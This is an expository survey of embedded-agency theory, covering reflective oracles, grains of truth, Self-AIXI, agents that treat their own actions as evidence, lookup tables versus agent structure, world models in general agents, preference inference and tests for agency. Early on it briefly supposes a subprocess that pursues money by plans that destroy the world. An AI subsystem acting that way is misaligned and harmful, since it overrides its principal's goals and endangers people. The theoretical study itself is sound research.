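*Embedded Agency* contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who acts in the real world. Alexei sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold every possible game in his mind. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She has no sharply defined inputs and outputs, and she is smaller than her environment. She can reason about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

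Emmy is too small to learn the way AIXI does. Alexei can start with all the possible worlds and rule them out one by one, but Emmy may be unable to store even one correct hypothesis in full detail. A memory of n bits has 2^n possible states, while a world that contains this memory and one extra switch has 2^(n+1), so the memory cannot have a separate state for each state of the world. Kleene's recursion theorem lets an agent obtain its own code, but it does not give the agent room for an exact record of itself and its surroundings.

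*Embedded Agency* divides the resulting problems into four groups. One concerns how an agent should choose when its choice is itself a fact about the world, and another concerns how it can trust a successor. A third concerns world models that fit inside the agent. These may have to describe the world at several levels of detail, and when the agent improves its model, it may discover that its goal refers to things that don't exist in the new one. The last concerns conflict between the agent and its own parts. For example, an agent that wants to save the world might start a subprocess whose only aim is to make money, and the subprocess might propose plans that make money but destroy the world.

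In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a formalism for agents like Emmy, called *space-time embedded intelligence*. The environment runs the agent's code, and the formalism assigns value to the program. Russell and Subramanian also score programs, but their machine is separate from the environment, which cannot alter the code. In Orseau and Ring's most extreme version, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. The technician's offer poses no special difficulty in this version, because he would just be changing some of those bits. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this version seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

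### An oracle for programs that consult it

Suppose two players of Matching Pennies know each other's source code and have unlimited computing power. Each chooses heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. If both programs are deterministic and each predicts the other correctly, no outcome is consistent. If the first plays heads, the second foresees it and plays tails, but then the first would have foreseen that and played tails too.

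*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that can answer questions about programs that use the same oracle. The players need this because they use the oracle themselves. A halting oracle, which tells whether ordinary programs stop, answers questions only about programs that don't use it. A program asks the reflective oracle whether some program M returns 1 with a probability above p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

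Because the oracle can randomise, it avoids the paradox that makes an ordinary predictor fail. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program's own probability of returning 1 is above one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − x.

1. If 1 − x were above one half, the oracle would have to say yes every time. Then x would be 1, and the program would never return 1.
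2. If 1 − x were below one half, the oracle would have to say no every time. Then x would be 0, and the program would always return 1.
3. Only x = 1/2 remains. The program returns 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may answer as it likes.

With a threshold of 0.3, the same reasoning gives x = 0.7. The program can never make the oracle wrong, because the oracle's answers are random exactly when a definite answer would be wrong.

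An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions 0 and 1. Let u(0) and u(1) be their utilities, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program E that returns 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2, and asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. It takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 otherwise. For instance, if action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75, E returns 1 with probability 0.375, so the agent takes the $20. The agent never runs E, so it avoids an endless regress when the environment contains another agent that reasons about it.

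In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The first player's E returns 1 with probability y, so that player must choose heads if y is above one half and tails if it is below. The second player's E returns 1 with probability 1 − x, so that player must choose heads if x is below one half and tails if it is above. Both conditions hold only if x and y are both one half, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

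Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the agents to it. Classical game theory starts from a list of players, whereas here the players are ordinary parts of a world program and the randomness in their strategies comes from the oracle. Each agent follows causal decision theory and holds the other players' programs fixed while it compares its own actions. Two of these agents therefore defect against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even if they run the same program.

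### A grain of truth

An agent with an oracle still has to learn whom it is playing against. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players who learn by Bayes' rule come close to a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game if each assigns positive probability to what the others will actually do. They called this condition a *grain of truth*.

It is hard to ensure that each player's beliefs include the other's actual strategy, because each player's strategy depends on that player's beliefs. Suppose player 1 has a list of strategies that player 2 might use, and works out the best reply given that list. If that reply isn't on player 2's list, we can add it. But the longer list changes player 2's best reply, which may now be missing from player 1's list, and so on. A list that works must already contain the best replies to beliefs about the strategies on it.

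A small list of strategies can include a player's best response to its beliefs about which of them the opponent uses. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one such list contains every strategy that cooperates until a set round, or until someone defects, and then defects forever. A player who is almost sure that the other will first defect in round 50 does best to defect from round 49, which is also a strategy on the list. But a player who considers only strategies on this list cannot learn to predict an opponent who plays tit for tat.

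Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein published the first large solution in 2016. Their class of strategies contains every strategy that a program with random bits and a reflective oracle can compute, including all computable strategies. A weighted mixture of all the strategies in the class is also in the class. So is a best reply to that mixture, because the oracle can make the necessary comparisons of expected payoffs. When a program might never halt, the oracle fills in the missing probability. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, report that the 2016 paper didn't quite state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one.

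Wyeth and colleagues also cover players who don't know the game, or even that other players exist. These players use *Thompson sampling* because Bayesian players can explore too little in such a broad class of environments. Each player picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. For any margin ε, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of the best reply approaches 1 over time.

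Earlier theorems seemed to rule out results like these. John Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can meet four reasonable-looking conditions at once. One condition requires that, for every randomised strategy in the class, some deterministic strategy always takes actions that the randomised one might well take. The class here breaks that condition because it contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about what program number t would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic program therefore disagrees with this strategy in at least one round.

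Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a more worrying problem. A rational player of Matching Pennies randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it. If someone adds a tiny random amount to each payoff, exact ties almost never occur, and the players either predict each other badly or fail to act on their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class contains only countably many games, so it leaves out almost all such changes, and that the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until the two values are equal. This answers Foster and Young's theorem, but it shows how heavily the result depends on the oracle.

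At least one reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the oracle's probabilities, though nobody can tell how close the current guess is. AIXI itself isn't limit-computable, but versions that accept a small loss are. Wyeth and Hutter therefore regard AIXI with a reflective oracle as an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. They consider its unlimited computing power a serious limitation. The theory describes agents that are as powerful as their world rather than small agents like Emmy.

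The players must also share an oracle. One oracle may have drivers keep left when they meet on a road and another may have them keep right, so drivers who consult different oracles could each reason perfectly and still crash. Wyeth and colleagues find a shared oracle hard to justify as a model of people in general, but suggest it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

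### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent can also be uncertain about its own policy. For example, a person might be deciding whether to pay $40 a month for a gym where each visit is worth $5 to her. Her best plan is to go twelve times a month, which would leave her $20 ahead. But based on her past record, she will probably go four times and lose $20. AIXI would reasonably judge the membership by the best plan because it would carry that plan out, but a person should judge it by what she expects to do.

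Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes its judgements in the second way. It has one set of beliefs about the environment and another about which policy it is running. For each available action, it estimates the total reward it would get if it then acted as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate, without searching through long plans. When it faces the technician's offer, Self-AIXI can at least represent a policy that presses the wrong button after the replacement, though it needs evidence before it assigns that policy a high probability.

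Even if an agent looks only one step ahead, the improvements accumulate. Each choice is slightly better than the one the agent had predicted it would make, and its self-model then learns to predict the improved choices. Meulemans and colleagues explain that if an agent plans k steps ahead and its self-model has learned to imitate that planning, planning k steps on top of that self-model amounts to planning 2k steps ahead, and so on.

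Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI ends up behaving like AIXI. Their proof assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers, but they gave no class of policies for which this is true. This is the grain-of-truth problem, except that the agent must consider its own policy rather than an opponent's. Wyeth and colleagues solve this problem with a reflective oracle, but the proof also needs another technical condition, which nobody has shown to hold for any choice of policies and environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) avoids such assumptions by having Self-AIXI take a random action with some small probability. The agent's behaviour then comes close to optimal in the long run, though its random actions carry the same dangers as those of the agent that occasionally tries the five-dollar bill.

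### When an agent's own action is evidence

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Its own actions therefore give it no information about anyone else, even an exact copy of itself. Using a single set of hypotheses to predict both actions and percepts removes this separation.

Wyeth and Hutter study the simplest agent of this kind, joint AIXI, which applies AIXI's preference for short programs to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. They prove that its predictions can fail even in an environment that repeats the agent's last action back to it. For some infinite sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct percepts shrinks towards zero. No program can produce such a sequence of actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would choose one. The failure also depends on programs that stop producing output,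 which make the probabilities of the next symbol add up to less than 1. If the agent scales these probabilities up to add up to 1, it learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes.

The hypotheses of the agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe are *universes*, each of which generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Suppose such an agent is about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The agent suspects that the other player thinks as it does, and gives these probabilities to four kinds of universe:

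| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Agent defects | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the agent cooperates, it rules out the bottom row, and the other player cooperates with probability 0.8, so cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If the agent defects, the other player cooperates with probability 0.2, so defecting is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. The agent therefore cooperates. Self-AIXI would use the overall probability of 0.5 in both cases, so it would value cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2, and would defect.

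Meulemans and colleagues measure how strongly a universe links the agent's policy π to its environment ν by

S = log [w(π and ν) / (w(π) × w(ν))],

where w is the agent's prior probability. For the universe in which both cooperate, this is log₂(0.4/0.25), or 0.68 bits. The figure is also the amount by which the link lowers the upper limit on the agent's total prediction error in that universe, from 2 bits to 1.32. In universes where the players act differently, the limit rises from 2 bits to 3.32. Averaged over the universes the agent considers possible, linked beliefs never predict worse than separate ones.

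A preference for short programs produces such links automatically. In a description of a universe, two unrelated agents with 1,000-bit programs take up 2,000 bits, while two copies of the same agent take up little more than 1,000. The prior therefore gives much more weight to a copy than to an unrelated program of the same length, though an opponent with a very short program, such as one that always defects, also gets considerable weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under this kind of prior an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

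The agents follow evidential decision theory, so they too can face undefined probabilities when considering actions they are certain not to take. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent to give every possible history a nonzero probability, for example by including a universe in which everything happens at random. But the agent's predictions about an action it never takes may then depend mostly on universes in which it behaves randomly, much as the agent that Soares and Fallenstein describe associates its best action with damage from cosmic rays.

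When the agents' hypotheses include the true universe, their predictions of what happens become accurate, and the agents approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. Each agent does what is best given its beliefs, including those about how its choice relates to the others' choices. This allows cooperation where a Nash equilibrium requires defection. But beliefs about actions that nobody takes can remain wrong. An agent that always cooperates with its supposed twin never finds out whether the twin would have defected if the agent had. Further conditions are needed for the agents to also approach an equilibrium that takes account of how similar they really are.

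The agents again need a reflective oracle or something like it to include the true universe. Meulemans and colleagues offer an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, which is a predictor for programs that may use that same predictor. They prove that one exists. They see their agents as idealised versions of current AI agents built on models that predict actions and observations in one sequence.

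### Hypotheses about which computations run

In Vanessa Kosoy's *infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), the agent's hypotheses are about which computations the world runs, and the agent's own program can be one of them. Wyeth and Hutter count it, along with Dai's updateless theory, among the more extreme departures from the AIXI framework. A theory of this kind needs a rule that determines, from a description of the physical world, which programs are running in it. MacAskill's cases of the foreign calculator and the US economy show why such a rule is hard to state.

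## What does behaviour reveal about the program behind it?

It is hard to tell which program a physical system runs, even with a full description of the system. Often an observer has only the system's behaviour, and may want to know whether the program models the world, has a goal and works out how to reach it, or only acts as if it did. The difference can matter even if both kinds of program would have behaved the same so far. *Behavior versus structure* argues that a program that acts like an agent on some inputs may not do so on others, whereas a program with the internal structure of an agent will go on acting like one.

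### A machine that looks up its replies

The philosopher Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. In his view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation and still differ in intelligence.

His example is a machine that holds typed conversations of limited length. Its programmers first write down every conversation of that length in which the machine's lines make sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the judge's next sentence, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and continues this way until time runs out.

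Nobody could build this machine. If the judge can choose among 1,000 sentences at each turn, the machine needs 1,000 replies for the first turn, a million for the second and 10^30 for the tenth. But Block's argument requires only that the machine is possible in principle. The machine would converse as sensibly as its programmers, but it would only be matching strings, and any intelligence in its replies would come from the programmers.

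Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine isn't intelligent but thinks its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows this. He compares the machine to a man who courts someone by repeating poetry a friend whispers to him, since it gives only the answers its programmers gave it in advance. However, a judge can't tell this from reading the conversation. She would also have to know how the programmers made the machine, which is more than most people mean by its behaviour.

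### Does acting like an agent require the structure of one?

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. Roughly, a program has agent structure if it contains a model of the world and a goal, and searches its possible outputs for one that the model predicts will achieve the goal.

Garrabrant's longer conjecture is that if a program behaves like an agent, there is agent structure in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention. A table that acts like an agent therefore need not be a counterexample. Block's machine, for example, fits the conjecture because programmers filled in its table. The third possibility matters if, say, a simple program prints every possible table. Some of those tables act like agents even though nobody designed them, but picking one out may take an agent.

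The conjecture could become true by definition. A *Sphex* wasp repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus, and may neither model the world nor search for plans. But it evolved through selection among many variants of its ancestors, and Garrabrant wants his definition to cover evolution. If any information about the surroundings counts as a world model, and any process that yields information about outcomes counts as a search, the conjecture is almost bound to hold and we learn little about the wasp from it. Garrabrant also sees a possible conflict with the spirit of Rice's theorem if one class of programs can be defined both by behaviour and by code. He hopes that a probabilistic claim covering the whole causal history might avoid this conflict.

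Altair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, outline what a theorem might look like. They imagine running every program in some large class in every environment in another class, and measuring how well each program does. The environments have to be varied, because if they were all mazes without loops, a program that always followed the left-hand wall would get out every time without any agent structure.

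They then discard the programs that do badly, and also those above a certain length, since for any successful program there could be a table that does equally well. The hoped-for theorem would give a function f such that

structure(p) ≥ f(ℓ, T, ε)

for every program p that is at most ℓ bits long and, after T steps, falls short of ideal performance by at most ε. The degree of structure might run from 0 for a table to 1 for an ideal agent. Ideally, f would approach 1 as programs ran for longer, came closer to ideal performance and had less room for tables. The length limit must still leave room for an ideal agent, because very short programs can't do well at anything complicated.

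Altair and colleagues do not yet call this a conjecture, because they have not defined the degree of structure or most of the other quantities. They accept that some programs might perform perfectly in the limit with no agent structure, and would find a proof of that equally exciting.

### Short programs cannot be long tables

One part of the problem is easier to make exact. Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, calculates how long a table has to be. Suppose someone tests a program on N inputs. On Harwood's definition, a table that passes the test stores a representation of every input and every output, which makes 2N entries. It can save space by using short codes for common entries, as long as the codes remain distinguishable. If entry i occurs n_i times, the most efficient code for it has log₂(2N/n_i) bits. The table therefore takes up at least

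L = Σ n_i log₂(2N/n_i)

bits, where the sum runs over the different entries. If no entry occurs twice, L is 2N log₂(2N).

For instance, suppose a program of 8,000 bits appears to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. A lookup table of 413 different inputs and their different outputs would take more than 8,000 bits, so once the program has given the right output for 413 different inputs, it can't be a lookup table. A program that computes the function directly stays the same length however many inputs it is tested on.

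Harwood's definition leaves out some tables. The table for the twenty lamps stores only answers, because a row's position identifies its input. That takes about a million bits, while the formula gives about 24 million. A commenter on Harwood's post similarly notes that a program could calculate a row number from the input and then look up the answer. Even so, a table that stores a separate answer for each input grows with the number of inputs, so it eventually becomes longer than any given program.

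Knowing that a program isn't just a table reveals very little about what it is. It may compute a different function that happens to agree with the expected one on every input tested, or it may be partly a table. For example, a program that squares the last digit of a number could work out the digit and then look up its square in a ten-row table. Harwood counts this as computing the function, because the program has captured something about how the function works. The tally program for the lamps is short and always right, but it has no goal and doesn't search for anything. Another commenter argues that for most predictions, the algorithm a program uses matters more than whether it is a table, and that almost all real programs combine tables with computation.

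### Are language models tables?

*LLMs as Giant Lookup Tables of Shallow Circuits* (2026) compares a language model to a table whose entries are short computations instead of finished answers. A model generates one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and each token carries about ten bits. If nothing else carried over from one step to the next, the model would have little room to store a plan.

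A reply in the comments disputes that premise. A model can also use attention to read the intermediate results it computed at earlier positions in the text. If it makes a decision in an early layer at one position, later layers can use that decision at every later position, even if it never appears in the text. Each transfer has to go to a later layer, and a model has only around a hundred layers, so the number of successive transfers is limited, but they can carry far more than ten bits. Another objection is that shallow circuits can be combined to produce almost any behaviour, since even a single logic gate is a shallow circuit.

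The size of a program's memory is a poor guide to whether the program is a lookup table. Block's machine is a lookup table, yet it has to keep track of the whole conversation, while the tally program carries only one bit from lamp to lamp.

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) states the comparison with a lookup table as a claim about behaviour: a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. One can test this by comparing performance on tasks that are equally difficult but not equally common, such as chess and "chmess", a version with slightly different rules. If the theory is right, changing the rules should harm a language model's play more than a person's. Such a result would be evidence about how well the model generalises, but it wouldn't show that the model is a lookup table, because a program that searches for good moves would also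 play badly if it represented the new rules poorly.

### Finding a world model in an agent's choices

An agent that succeeds at many different tasks seems to need some knowledge of how the world works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*. They assume an agent that receives a goal as well as observations and never acts at random. Its environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. They also assume that, for every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

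In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.7 each time a robot pushes it, and a researcher wants to find out that probability. She gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or press a blue button and then have it open more than k times.

The researcher needs to know only which button the robot would press. Blue succeeds with probability 0.65 when k is 6, and red succeeds with probability 0.62 when k is 7, so a robot that chooses well switches from blue to red when k reaches 7. From this switch the researcher infers, without ever pushing the door, that it opens about seven times in ten. If the goal involved a hundred pushes, she could find the probability to about the nearest hundredth.

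In general, if P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.07. Even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if its success rate on long enough goals stays at or above some fixed share of the best possible rate. But it need not know much about rare events, because a small error can still be many times larger than a very small probability. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only immediate results, its policy need not limit these probabilities at all.

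They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. But as the agents learned to handle longer goals, the average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or act at random, provided that δ is below one half. For example, a robot with δ = 0.1 must press the better button more than half the time whenever that button succeeds with probability above 0.556, so in the door example its more frequent choice still changes when k reaches 7. Agents must know more if they have to cope with changes to the environment itself. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt,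 2024) shows that an agent that adapts to a wide enough range of these changes must have learned what causes what.

People use the term "world model" in many ways, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy can be regarded as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues prove a claim of this kind, that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but they point out that this doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. Their method examines only the policy, so it recovers the same model from any two programs with the same policy. A table with a row for every goal and history would contain a world model in this sense, although a program that looked up its actions in the table would never consult that model.

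According to Cifuentes, the number of goals with n steps grows doubly exponentially in n, so a table with a row for each goal would have to be enormous. A program of realistic length that can handle all of them must therefore exploit some pattern in the goals, though not necessarily by planning.

### Separating goals from ways of planning

The door method works because the researcher chooses the robot's goal. More often, an observer knows how the world works and wants to infer someone's goal. Computer scientists call this *inverse reinforcement learning*. The usual methods assume that the person plans well, apart from random mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows what happens without that assumption.

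They describe a person by a reward function, which represents her goals, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. Suppose she always takes cake instead of salad. Either of these descriptions fits:

- Cake is worth 1 and salad 0, and she takes whatever is worth most.
- Cake is worth 0 and salad 1, and she takes whatever is worth least.

A third possibility is that both are worth nothing to her and her planner picks cake regardless. Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any policy there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. More observation can't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer knows the whole policy. This matters to anyone who wants to help her, because whatever the helper does, some compatible reward function makes the resulting loss at least half the worst possible loss.

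An observer might prefer the simplest explanation, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that explain a policy also generate it in one short step, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. The three explanations of the cake add very little to the length of the policy's program, so they are all close to the minimum length. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner takes only a few more instructions, so simplicity doesn't distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

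A realistic account of a person would probably be much more complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to specify the size of every such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture supported by examples. They also have to assume a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the realistic account is very short.

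Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, but people seem to share many of them, since they often agree about when someone is behaving irrationally. One method they discuss starts with a planner that makes only random errors and adjusts it to fit systematic ones. Another is to work out the best planner for a mind with human limits, as Lewis and colleagues do. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this second method is extremely difficult in practice and assumes that people have roughly the same goals as evolution, which they don't.

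Reading the program's code would resolve some of the ambiguity. If the code never uses a reward, an observer can rule out explanations in which the reward guides the choice. But one program may store 1 for cake and choose the option with the highest number, while another stores −1 and chooses the lowest. If the two differ only in the programmer's choice of sign, it would be a mistake to conclude that the agents want opposite things.

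### What if its actions had different effects?

An observer can learn more by changing the consequences of a system's actions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) calls a system an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different consequences. A rock may block a pipe perfectly, but it isn't an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The experimenter can change the 0.75 or the 0.9 and let the mouse learn about the change over repeated trials.

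| Mouse ends up on the chosen side | Cheese is on the right | Success going right | Success going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If the mouse is after the cheese, it will switch to the left when only one of the numbers changes and stay on the right when both do. A mechanical toy that always rolls right will succeed just as often in the first row, but it won't switch.

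The experimenter can also find out what the mouse is trying to get. If she makes its final position independent of its choice, the mouse stops responding to where the cheese is, because its choice no longer makes a difference. If she makes getting cheese independent of the mouse's position, it stops responding to changes in the ice. The mouse therefore cares about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn experiments like these into algorithms that identify a system's decisions and goals. They prove that the results are correct under several assumptions, including that agents always make the best choice once they have learned about a change.

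Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether the observer includes the process that created it. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a training process may count as an agent even when the trained AI system, which no longer learns, does not. Garrabrant's conjecture includes causal history for much the same reason.

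This test also concerns behaviour rather than internal structure. In Russell and Subramanian's sense, a mouse that learns has a single policy covering all its trials, and only its actions within a trial change. A table with a row for every possible series of earlier trials would switch sides just as the mouse does, so it would count as an agent.

The result also depends on what the experimenter measures. If she records the mouse's position but leaves out the cheese, the method identifies the position as the mouse's goal. If two agents, such as a person and a robot assistant, share a goal, the method may treat them as one agent.

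*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) takes the opposite approach, examining a machine's internal states and ignoring how it was created. A machine counts as an agent if those states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs within a decision problem where it has only partial information. Under this approach, even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as influencing the world, though its "actions" exist only in the interpretation.
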